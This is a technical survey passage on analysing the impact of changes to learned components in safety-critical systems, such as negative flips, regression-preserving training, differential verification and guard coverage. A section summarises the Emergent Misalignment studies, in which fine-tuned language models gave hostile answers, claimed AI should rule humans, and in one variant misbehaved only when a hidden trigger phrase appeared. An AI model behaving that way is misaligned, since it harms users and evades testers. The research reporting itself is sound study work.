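For *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 engineers from two teams, one in Sweden and one in India, at a company that makes industrial control systems. The product dates from the 1980s and has more than a million lines of code. Before developers commit a change, they fill in a form with 12 questions, including which documents need changing and which test cases to run. The completed forms become part of the safety case.

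The engineers do impact analysis about once a week on average, and it takes them between 50 and 100 hours a year. Their estimates for a typical analysis ranged from five minutes to two days. The estimates vary partly because developers cannot easily separate the analysis from the work of understanding the problem. Some engineers may also be more diligent than others. Two senior developers said that even a quick analysis takes an hour or two, and one of them added that this assumes you fill in the form "honestly, without copy-paste".

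The engineers struggled to decide which tests to run, which requirements a change affected and which documents needed an update. None of them named the source code as a major difficulty. A senior developer said it was "quite difficult" to identify tests that a change affects only indirectly. Another engineer could not tell whether his answers were right, because nobody else checked them: "I am the judge." The study covers one company, and the hours are the engineers' own estimates. But even with written code, a standard form and decades of documents, the developers had trouble identifying indirect effects on tests, and almost all the effects that matter with the van's detector are indirect.

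Engineers in other industries report similar problems. De la Vara and colleagues surveyed people who had analysed how changes affect safety evidence, and collected 97 valid responses from 28 countries between November 2013 and January 2014. Of the 16 fields represented, aerospace had the most respondents. They were asked how much tools help them when a particular kind of item changes.

| Item that changes | Analysis fully manual | Highly automated or fully automatic |
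|---|---|---|
| Source code | 31.5% | 20.6% |
| Requirements | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Safety analysis results | 40.8% | 11.8% |
| Safety cases | 56.1% | 2.8% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68.1% | 1.4% |

Tools help most with code and least with assumptions. The van's assumptions include that there will be no snow and that the planner will nearly always brake before the guard does. De la Vara and colleagues point out that engineers mishandled a change in assumptions before the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

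The answers about safety cases are also worrying. About 29% of respondents said that changes had never affected a safety case, or had done so in only a few projects. A safety case consists largely of references to other documents, so changes to those documents could be expected to affect it more often. Some teams may write their safety cases late, after most of the changes, or the changes may not have mattered to the argument. De la Vara and colleagues also consider the possibility that many practitioners do not manage changes to safety cases adequately.

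Half the respondents said that tools had been insufficient in most or all of their projects, and a third said that in most or all of their projects it had been difficult to determine how a change affects safety. People with more experience reported these problems only slightly less often. Complaints about tools were not clearly less common where there was more automation, so automating the search for affected items may not be enough.

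The researchers recruited volunteers, largely through LinkedIn groups and mailing lists. The survey predates the wide use of deep learning in vehicles. It also records only what respondents remember doing, so it cannot show how often their analyses were wrong.

### How accurately engineers and tools predict effects

Measuring errors requires comparing a prediction with what the change actually affected. Researchers usually report two figures, precision and recall. Suppose a change to the van affects five documents, and a tool lists ten, including two of those five. Precision is the share of listed items that are affected, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. Recall is the share of affected items that the tool listed, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. Low precision wastes time, but low recall is usually worse for safety because it leaves effects unexamined.

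The trace from the detector looks thorough because it lists everything, which guarantees perfect recall. If the trace leads to all 1,000 test drives and the new detector changes the outcome of 20, recall is 100% but precision is 2%.

People tend to make the opposite error. In *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, Lindvall and Sandahl (1998) found that developers underestimated how many parts of an existing system would have to change to meet a new requirement. This question is narrower than the one about the van because it concerns only code that somebody will have to edit. A developer who forgets a part will often discover the mistake when the program fails to build or the new feature does not work, but a developer who forgets about children in orange coats gets no such reminder.

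Jørgensen and Sjøberg studied 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company and found that the most experienced did not predict maintenance problems better than the others. However, experience with the particular application was associated with fewer major unexpected problems. For the van, this suggests asking the engineer who tuned the tracker rather than the most senior person.

A record of past changes can supplement both tracing and memory. *Practical guidelines for change recommendation using association rule mining* explains that dependency analysis tends to overstate the impact of a change, so a tool can look instead for items that engineers have repeatedly changed together. If the van's developers have retrained the detector 15 times and adjusted the tracker's threshold on 12 of those occasions, a tool can recommend checking the threshold after the next retraining, with a confidence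 of 12/15, or 80%. But if they should have adjusted the guard's 1.5 seconds after retraining and never did, the history gives no reason to check it.

ImpRec has had the best industrial test of any such tool. It recommends items other than source code, such as documents and tests, that a change may affect. Borg, Wnuk and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System*, evaluated it at a process automation company. They simulated its use on 12 years of issue reports and found about 40% of the truly affected items among its first ten recommendations. They then gave it to two development teams on different continents, whose members said in interviews that they found it valuable.

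The 40% is a recall figure, so a developer who checked only those ten items would have missed more than half of the impact. That is acceptable for a tool that reminds engineers what to check, but far too low for one used to decide what to leave untested. The results of a simulation on old reports also depend on how complete those reports are. If an engineer in 2005 overlooked a document, the evaluation may count it as unaffected.

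ImpRec helps engineers look things up, which is much of what they do in impact analysis. *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (Borg, Alégroth and Runeson, 2017), a later interview study, describes impact analysis as a task that depends on finding information in databases of code, requirements, designs and tests. Better searching helps when somebody has written the answer down, but no database contains the new detector's score for a child it has never encountered.

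### Prototypes for learned components

Two groups published prototypes in 2022 that link a learned component to its safety case. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) concerns a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. Such a vehicle may be safe in one factory but unsafe in another where corridors are narrower or vehicles drive faster.

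They turn each piece of evidence and each assumption into a measurable quantity or a logical formula, and attach tags to it. One assumption concerns needless stops. The detector may report an object that isn't there, and the safety case treats this as a nuisance and not a danger, provided that nothing hits the vehicle from behind. Let d(t) be the distance to the vehicle behind at time t, b the longest distance that the vehicle behind needs to brake, and T the longest time that the front vehicle needs to stop. In simplified form, the assumption is:

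if d(t) ≥ b and the front vehicle brakes for a false detection at time t, then d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T.

The tags for this formula include "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If a factory raises its speed limit, an engineer searches for those tags, and the tool finds the assumption and can recalculate whether it still holds. If all the evidence still holds, the engineer only updates the stored values, although Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence fails, the team tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data. Some changes alter the argument itself, and a person needs to rework it. Replacing a detector that draws boxes with one that labels every pixel is one example, because the new detector makes different kinds of mistakes.

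Retraining the detector does not make a formula like this false, because the formula covers every false detection, whatever the cause. Its condition is harder to meet for the delivery van, because a factory can make its vehicles keep their distance but the van's operator cannot make a lorry driver do so. The tags also have the same problem as the dependency graph. After retraining, the relevant tag is "detection", which would apply to most of the evidence about the van, and the tool can update the detector's measured performance only after somebody has tested the new network.

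*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents a semi-automated method for arguments that the data used for a learned component are sufficient. When the range of inputs changes, the method analyses the effect on items such as datasets and performance requirements, and recommends how safety engineers should respond. The researchers implemented it in FASTEN, an engineering environment.

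This kind of analysis suits a change in the operating domain. If the operator wanted to run the van in snow, the analysis could trace that change to a lack of winter pictures in the training set. It also suits part of the roadworks request, because developers can check which kinds of roadworks their pictures leave out. The request also raises the question of how retraining affects the van's response to inputs that have not changed, such as a child at dusk, and comparing datasets will not show that.

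Cheng and colleagues showed that a tool can store a tagged safety argument, search it and highlight the evidence that a change has invalidated. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their method on a pedestrian detector for automated driving. These demonstrations show that the procedures can run, but they don't provide error rates. To measure an error rate, somebody would have to apply the tool to, say, 50 changes whose effects are already known, and count the effects it missed and the items it flagged needlessly. For Cheng and colleagues' tool, the result would depend heavily on how carefully people had tagged the evidence.

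Newer work has looked more at developers' difficulties than at the accuracy of such tools. For *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (2025), You, Wang and colleagues interviewed 22 deep-learning developers from various fields about testing systems that keep changing. They report that developers find this difficult, and they identify practices that help. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) also draws on interviews with practitioners about testing, debugging and repairing networks. Such interviews can show where developers need help, but not how many regressions a given practice would catch.

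*Zeno* (2023), which presents a tool for evaluating how models behave, reports earlier interviews with 18 practitioners, all of whom updated their models. One team had to change its speech-to-text supplier because an update stopped the service from transcribing filler words such as "um", which the team's product needed. Practitioners also ran their evaluations inconsistently and in different tools, so they often lost the history of how earlier versions had performed. If the van's developers kept only the old detector's overall accuracy, they would have to run the old network again to find out which pictures it got right, and they can do that only if they saved both the network and the pictures.

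## Experiments and proofs that compare old and new models

The van's developers can run the old and new detectors on the same labelled pictures and count the answers that changed. They cannot get this count from a trace through the design.

### Counting negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the measure that most later work uses. For N test cases, where yᵢ is the correct label of case i, the negative flip rate is

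NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1(oldᵢ = yᵢ and newᵢ ≠ yᵢ)

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum counts the negative flips. A detector outputs boxes, so its developers have to decide what counts as a case. They might treat each labelled object as one case, and count the answer as right if the detector draws a box with the correct label, a score of at least 0.5 and enough overlap with the object.

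Suppose the old detector makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. The new one corrects 200 of them but makes 100 errors on cases that the old one got right, so it makes 400 errors in total and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. The negative flip rate is only 100/10,000, or 1%, but a quarter of the new detector's errors are ones the old detector did not make. The operator may have worked around some of the old errors, for instance by keeping vans off a street where the detector missed a crossing, but has no workarounds yet for the new ones.

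Average accuracy does not show how many cases an update breaks, because it depends only on the difference between the cases gained and the cases lost. If a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, an update that corrects 100 of them and makes no new ones reaches 96% accuracy, and so does an update that corrects all 500 and makes 400 new ones. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes two updates of a malware detector that have the same net effect on accuracy, although one produces 1 negative flip (a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) in 10 cases and the other produces 3 in 10.

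Published rates are not always comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases that the old model got right, which gives 100/9,500 in the example, or 1.05%. The two rates differ much more when the old model is poor. If it gets only half of the 10,000 cases right and the new model gets 500 of those wrong, the rate is 5% of all cases but 10% of the cases that the old model got right.

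Even a correctly calculated rate treats a lost pedestrian and a mislabelled parked car as equal. Grouping the cases by hazard corrects for this. The same 10,000 cases might break down like this:

| Group | Cases | Old errors | Corrected | Newly wrong | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 2,000 | 250 | 170 | 10 | 90 |
| Vehicles and other objects | 5,500 | 150 | 20 | 20 | 150 |
| Pedestrians by day | 2,200 | 80 | 8 | 10 | 82 |
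| Pedestrians at dusk | 300 | 20 | 2 | 60 | 78 |

The detector improves at roadworks, as the operator asked, but it now misses 26% of pedestrians at dusk, up from 7%. Pedestrians at dusk are too small a group for this to change the overall average much. Measuring them separately reveals the problem, but only if someone thought beforehand to treat dusk as its own slice.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, suggest that developers can also measure flips on critical use cases instead of the ordinary test data. For the van, these might include every recorded near miss and every child the fleet has encountered near a road. The flip rate on these cases would not estimate how often flips happen in traffic, but each flip would deserve a person's attention.

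### How often models flip

The early measurements are from image classifiers, which choose one label for a whole picture. Yan and colleagues at Amazon compared two networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Each was right on 78.3% of the test pictures, yet they gave different answers on 10.4%. If gains and losses are equal, replacing one network with the other produces a negative flip rate of about 5%, with no improvement in accuracy.

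They then measured flips for several kinds of update. The last column of this table shows the flip rate divided by the new model's error rate.

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flip rate | Share of errors that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network and data, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 21% |
| Larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 19% |
| Twice as many pictures per class | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 17% |
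| 1,000 classes instead of 500 | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% | 34% |

Adding pictures is the update most like the van's. It cut the error rate by almost five percentage points, but about one in six of the remaining errors was new. The networks made errors far more often than a vehicle's maker would accept, so these results don't predict the van's flip rate.

The first row of the table shows that retraining on identical data already produces many flips, so a flip after the roadworks update may have nothing to do with roadworks. The van's developers could check this by retraining the old detector on its old pictures with a new random start. If the retrained detector also stops detecting children at dusk, the cause is the instability of training, and removing some of the roadworks pictures will not help. Yan and colleagues found that new networks still had negative flips when their training started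 from the old network's weights.

Xie and colleagues found much the same in language models a year later. They fine-tuned Google's language model BERT, training it further on smaller sets of examples, for tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. On four tasks, changing only the random start produced flip rates between 2.32% and 4.17%, while average accuracy changed by less than one point. Using a larger version of BERT to recognise duplicate questions raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of cases flipped, eight times the gain. The 4.17% rate came from a test set of only about 400 sentence pairs, so it represents about 17 pairs, though each figure is an average over five runs.

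These studies are several years old, and models have since become much more accurate, but newer models still get some questions wrong that their predecessors got right. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of language models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On a set of short programming problems, each newer model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the older model had solved, or at least 8% in every case. These counts are small. Sheng and Lu also took only one answer per model and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the results don't show how often a current frontier model that can reason at length fails on problems its predecessor solved.

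A model can also regress in properties other than accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) examined resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. It compared seven image classifiers hardened against such attacks. Even when the new model resisted attacks better on average, it was vulnerable on roughly 2% to 6% of pictures where the attack had failed against the old one. A van's developers who count flips only on unaltered photographs would miss this kind of regression.

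### Models with equal scores that behave differently

The flips above all occurred on test data that resembled the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google (2020) studied how models behave on other data. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other data.

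In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary ImageNet test, but more than 2 points on coarsely pixelated versions of the pictures. The researchers found the same pattern in models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs, when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

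This is a more serious problem for the van than a few flips on known pictures. Suppose its developers train ten new detectors and all score 96% on the ordinary test. One may cope with rain on the lens much better than another, but that test would not help the developers choose between them. They need stress tests, which use deliberately difficult or unusual conditions. With a good set of these, they can find and release the detector that does best. But the results apply only to the conditions tested, so a detector that does best with rain and glare may still be the worst of the ten on orange coats.

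The experiment by D'Amour and colleagues also shows that producing a new detector by the same procedure as the old one, with the same score, does not justify reusing the old stress-test results in a safety case. Somebody has to repeat the stress tests on the exact network that will be deployed.

### Narrow training that changed general behaviour

Side effects can appear in cases that do not resemble the new training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported an example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The examples covered no other subject.

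The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended dangerous acts or claimed that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate depended heavily on the questions and was about 6% on a larger set that the researchers had fixed in advance.

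A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not misbehave in this way. Another control model was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but in its training data the user asked for the code for a computer security class. That model showed almost none of the effect. An analyst who compared only the code in the two insecure-code training sets would therefore have found no difference between a harmless update and a harmful one.

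In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The resulting model misbehaved often when the phrase was present and almost never without it. The model would have passed an ordinary regression test unless a tester happened to use the phrase.

Later work confirmed that the effect also occurs with training data other than insecure code and in models other than GPT-4o. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. They reached misalignment rates of up to 40% and found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

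These experiments do not show that retraining a detector on correctly labelled roadworks would change its behaviour so broadly. The training data were deliberately harmful, and the models were language models, in which one general disposition can affect answers on every subject. A detector that outputs boxes has no obvious counterpart to such a disposition. The experiments are more directly relevant to robots and vehicles that use a language model to plan or to interpret instructions. For those systems, testers cannot safely confine regression tests to the subject of the new training data.

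### Training the new model to keep old answers

Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. The simplest way is distillation, in which the new network learns partly by imitating another network's outputs. Ordinary distillation from the old detector would preserve its mistakes as well, so Yan and colleagues gave more weight to the cases that the old network got right. They call this focal distillation. For each training picture, they add a penalty of this form to the usual training objective:

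penalty = [α + β × 1(old network is right)] × D(new, old)

D measures how far the new network's outputs are from the old one's. In the version that worked best for retraining the same network, D is half the sum of the squared differences between the raw scores. Suppose the old network gives a picture a raw score of 3 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "cone", and the new one gives 2 and 1.5. Then D = ½ × (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty is 3.75 if the old network was right and 0.625 if it was wrong, so the new network is penalized much less for differing from the old one where the old one made a mistake.

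When the same network was retrained on ImageNet, the penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. The penalty reduced accuracy much more in a larger update that combined a bigger network with more training data. That update alone lowered the error rate from about 35% to 23.8%, with 3.56% negative flips. Adding the penalty reduced negative flips to 2.34%, but the error rate then fell only to 28.6%. Avoiding about 1.2 points of negative flips therefore meant giving up almost five points of accuracy. Raising β to 20 produced more errors and more negative flips than using no penalty.

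This trade could be better or worse for the van than the published results suggest, because they count every picture equally. If the flips that the penalty prevents involve pedestrians and the lost accuracy is in telling vans from lorries, the operator should accept the trade.

Averaging the outputs of several networks, called an ensemble, also reduces flips. Yan and colleagues used 16 networks on each side of the update, and the flip rate fell to 1.70%. The quirks of individual networks partly cancel out in the average, so two averages agree more often than two single networks. But the van would have to run 16 networks on every camera frame, and the old detector would have to be an ensemble too. Xie and colleagues tried ensembles and distillation on language tasks. When only the random start changed, combining five models cut flips by 56% on average and distillation cut them by 31%. When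 the new model was larger, distillation cut flips by 36% and the ensemble by 21%. On one large task, however, distillation raised the flip rate from 3.56% to 4.32%.

Adding a new class, such as "trench", makes the problem harder because it shrinks the margins by which the network recognises existing classes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a constant to the raw score of every new class during training. This favours the new classes, so the network has to learn to recognise the old classes by a wider margin to get them right. The developers remove the constant before using the network. To limit the harm to accuracy on the new classes, the network also learns to imitate a separate model trained on all the classes.

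On ImageNet, this method lowered the flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09% with almost no change in overall error, and it beat the earlier methods it was tested against. Developers have to train an extra network to use it, and a flip rate of 6% is still far too high for a safety function.

### Blending the old and new weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, proposed a cheaper method. They start training from the old network's weights, then take a weighted average of the old and new weights:

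blended weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

The blended network is the new network when α = 0 and the old one when α = 1. Developers can try many values of α without retraining, and the blended network runs as fast as either original.

Six experiments tested blending on systems that classify short texts. One system sorts requests to a voice assistant into 60 kinds. Retraining it from the general-purpose base model on 1,500 examples instead of 1,000 raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4%, with 3.3% negative flips. Blending kept accuracy at 83.4% and lowered the flip rate to 1.4%. For a banking assistant, blending lowered the flip rate from 3.0% to 0.8%, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Blending failed to reduce flips in only one experiment, which added a fourth topic to a classifier of news articles. The blended model flipped 3.6% of cases and the ordinary retrained model 3.5%.

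The toy detector that decides between cones and pedestrians shows how blending can fail. Retraining changed only one weight, a, from 0.7 to 0.9. The detector detects the dirty cone only if a is at least 0.875, and the child in the orange coat only if a is at most 0.8, so every blend of 0.7 and 0.9 misses at least one of them. A real network has many more weights, and a blend that detects both will often exist, but this is not guaranteed.

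Reducing flips in one measure can also make another measure worse. Angioni and colleagues applied focal distillation to ten updates of their attack-resistant classifiers. Compared with simply installing the new model, it reduced ordinary negative flips by an average of 1.6 percentage points and improved accuracy by 4.6 points. But the error rate under attack rose by an average of 15 points, and in the worst case from 41% to 84%, probably because they fine-tuned the networks on clean pictures, so the training did nothing to preserve resistance. Their own method, which also trains on attacked pictures, avoided nearly all of this damage but reduced ordinary flips less.

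Angioni and colleagues also prove that limiting regression does not harm learning in the long run. As the number of training examples n grows, the model approaches the best model that satisfies the limit, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate. The proof assumes that all examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the model will meet later. This assumption may not hold for the van, because streets change with the seasons. The proof also does not give the van's developers a maximum number of flips for the network they have.

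Another option is to keep the old model in service and send risky cases back to it, as Sheng and Lu demonstrated. In a van, this means running two detectors and choosing between them within a fraction of a second. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a related approach for models that answer questions about images. The model can decline to answer, and its developers set the threshold for declining by counting how many originally correct answers the model would lose. A van cannot abstain in the same way, but it can slow down when its detector is unsure.

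### Choosing which cases to check

All these counts require correct labels. The fleet may record a million new pictures in a week, and paying people to label them all is expensive, although running both detectors on them costs little.

In a negative flip, the old detector was right and the new one is wrong, so their answers must differ. As in differential testing, people therefore need to check only the cases where the detectors disagree. In the example with 10,000 cases, these are the 200 corrections, the 100 negative flips and any cases where both detectors are wrong in different ways. Checking these few hundred cases would reveal every flip. But with a million pictures, even a disagreement rate of 3% leaves 30,000 to check, so the developers need to decide which to look at first.

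Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, published a method for this in August 2026. They give the example of a hospital that retrains a model to predict which patients will return to intensive care. A physician needs 10 to 15 minutes to verify each prediction, so the hospital can check only a small share of the records. RiskBlend ranks the records by combining four signals:

- how close the record is to known regressions in a labelled validation set
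- how much the predicted probability changed between versions
- whether the prediction crossed the decision threshold, or moved while close to it
- how much the nearby training examples changed

The method weights each signal by how well it ranks known regressions in the validation set. Srinivasan and Raphael measure success by the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. If a list has n cases, of which m are regressions at positions T₁ to Tₘ, then

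APFD = 1 − (T₁ + … + Tₘ)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

For ten cases with regressions at positions 1 and 3, this gives 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If the regressions are at positions 8 and 10, it gives 0.15. A random order gives about 0.5.

RiskBlend averaged between 0.86 and 0.96 on four datasets and beat four alternatives in all 80 combinations of dataset, type of update and type of classifier. This result is weaker than it appears, because the three serious alternatives were designed to find errors of any kind and examined only the new model. Srinivasan and Raphael did not compare RiskBlend with a simple list that puts every disagreement between the models first. Such a list would probably do well, since it places all the regressions ahead of every case on which the models agree.

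Their own analysis is consistent with this. Removing the signal for threshold crossings lowered APFD the most, by 0.03 to 0.07. Removing the change in nearby training examples made almost no difference, and removing the change in probability slightly improved the ranking. Sheng and Lu, who tried to predict flips in language models, likewise found that combining several signals rarely beat the best single one, and that the best signal depended on the task. The model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple arithmetic, while measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped more often with harder mathematics and programming.

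The benchmarks also leave it unclear how well the method would work for the van. All four datasets are tables of 30,000 to 102,000 records on subjects such as bank customers and hospital patients, and each has only two possible answers. The classifiers are older kinds, such as decision trees. Srinivasan and Raphael made the updates themselves by adding noisy copies of records, adding features or changing how the data were prepared. Between about 4% and 14% of cases were regressions on average, and they acknowledge that the method works less well when regressions are very rare. They leave images and deep networks to future work. Images would need a new definition of the distance between two records, because two pictures of the same child can differ in almost every pixel.

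APFD also weights every regression equally. A ranking could score 0.95 even if the one regression involving a child in an orange coat is near the bottom of the list, too low to be checked before the labeling budget runs out. The van's developers could reduce this risk by ranking disagreements about people separately and checking all of those first.

### Proving that two networks stay close

Developers can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, however many pictures they compare. Differential verification proves a limit on how much the outputs of two networks can differ for any input in a stated region. The theoretical obstacles to comparing arbitrary programs don't rule this out, because a network of fixed size performs a fixed number of simple operations.

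The advantage of analysing both networks together is visible in a very small example. Let x measure how orange a child's coat is, from 0 to 1. Each detector computes one internal value h and then a pedestrian score:

old: h = max(0, x − 0.2), score = 0.9 − 0.5 × h

new: h = max(0, 1.1 × x − 0.2), score = 0.9 − 0.5 × h

The step max(0, …), known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and is common in neural networks.

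An analyst could work out the range of each network separately. The old h lies between 0 and 0.8, so the old score lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The new h lies between 0 and 0.9, so the new score lies between 0.45 and 0.9. From these ranges alone, the analyst can conclude only that the new score is at most 0.45 lower or 0.40 higher than the old one, which is too wide a range to be useful.

Tracking the difference between the old and new models directly gives a much better answer. Before the ReLU step, the new value exceeds the old one by 0.1 × x, which lies between 0 and 0.1. The ReLU step cannot reverse the order of two numbers or push them further apart, so the difference in h also lies between 0 and 0.1. Multiplying this difference by −0.5 shows that the new score is never higher than the old one and at most 0.05 lower. This holds for every coat colour between 0 and 1, including colours nobody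 has photographed.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) automated this reasoning in *ReluDiff*. The tool calculates limits on the difference between two networks of the same structure, layer by layer. If the final limit is too loose, it divides the input region into smaller pieces and tries again. They tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units each. Their largest networks recognised handwritten digits and had four hidden layers of 1,024 units. *NeuroDiff*, a successor from the same year, calculated tighter limits for similar networks, often much faster.

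More recent tools are faster and can answer more kinds of question. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, report a median speed-up of more than 300 times over a leading general-purpose verifier on networks from particle physics. They also developed a way to prove that two networks choose the same label wherever one of them is sufficiently confident. Such a proof is closer to what a van's developers need than a limit on how much their raw scores differ.

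Incremental verification reuses work from a proof about the old network to prove the same property of the new one. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) recorded how a verifier divided the input region for the old network and started from that division when they checked the new one. This made verification 2.4 times faster on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on the aircraft networks. The method saves time in repeating a proof after each update, but only if someone has already proved the property for the old network.

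These methods suit small changes best. ReluDiff's experiments compared networks with nearly identical copies whose weights had lower numerical precision, which engineers use to make a network run faster or use less memory. A retrained detector may differ much more from the old version, and the limits on the difference between their outputs then become too loose to be informative. The input regions for the digit networks were also small, each covering slight changes to one picture. Nobody can specify the region "all pictures of a child in an orange coat at dusk", for the same reason that nobody can completely define a pedestrian.

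Even a correct proof over the right region would not show that the change is safe, because a small drop in a score can completely change what the planner receives. In the example, the new score is at most 0.05 lower than the old one. For the most orange coat, with x = 1, the old score is 0.50 and the new one is 0.45. The tracker's threshold is 0.5, so it keeps the child with the old detector but loses the child with the new one, and the planner gets no track of the child.

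The proof is more useful if the developers can also show that the old detector's scores exceeded the tracker's threshold by more than the possible drop. If every old score in the region were at least 0.56, a drop of at most 0.05 would leave every new score at 0.51 or more, and the tracker would keep every child. Like any comparison with the old detector, though, the limit on the difference would not reveal mistakes that both detectors make.

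For the roadworks update, the developers retrained the detector to change its answers near cones, so they do not want the old and new models to agree closely everywhere. They could try to prove that the models agree closely away from roadworks, but they would have to define where roadworks end. Differential verification is more practical when they later compress the finished detector to fit the van's computer, because compression is not meant to change its answers. Even then, a limit on how much the scores for each frame can differ does not determine how the van will brake, because the tracker and planner combine many frames.

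## Simulation studies of the whole system after a change

Developers can test how a new detector affects the van's driving by simulating the van with each version in the same traffic. They can then check whether a better detector makes the van safer.

### A better driver and a less effective guard

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied this question in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network, the controller, drove the car. It learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the researchers saved versions of it at five points in its training, labelled C1 to C5. C5 was the safest, but more training did not always help, since C3 crashed more often than C2.

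Every controller had the same guard, written in ordinary code with no learning. The guard used a simulated laser scanner, a different sensor from the controller's. It estimated the distance and speed of objects ahead from two successive scans and braked hard if the car was about to hit something.

Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. It first drove each scenario without the guard until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the recorded drive with the guard on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

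The main measure is the guard's coverage, the share of crashes that it prevents:

coverage = crashes the guard prevented / crashes without the guard

crashes per km with the guard = crashes per km without it × (1 − coverage)

The table compares C2 and C5, the two best controllers. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the whole town.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without guard, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with guard, C2 → C5 |
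|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when each ran alone, but 18% more often when each ran with the guard. The guard's code was the same throughout, and it made every controller safer. C5 had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the guard could have prevented, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the guard could not prevent.

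This result undermines safety arguments in which engineers measure the guard's coverage once and multiply it by the hazard rate of each new controller. If they had applied C2's coverage to C5, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels, which is 39% below the simulated car's rate of 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and guard together after every change to the learned part.

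An invented example shows when an improvement backfires. Suppose the van meets two kinds of hazard (situations in which it would crash without the guard). The guard prevents 95% of crashes when the obstacle is in plain view, but only 20% when a person steps out from between parked cars.

| Per million km | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in plain view | 80 | 20 |
| People stepping out | 20 | 30 |
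| Crashes despite the guard | 4 + 16 = 20 | 1 + 24 = 25 |
| Coverage | 80% | 50% |

The new detector halves the number of hazards, but crashes rise by a quarter, even though the guard handles each kind of hazard as well as before. If the number of people stepping out had stayed at 20, crashes would have fallen to 17, although coverage would still have dropped, to 57.5%, so lower coverage is not always a bad sign. When the guard handles each kind of hazard as well as before, an update makes the van less safe only if it adds hazards that the guard handles badly.

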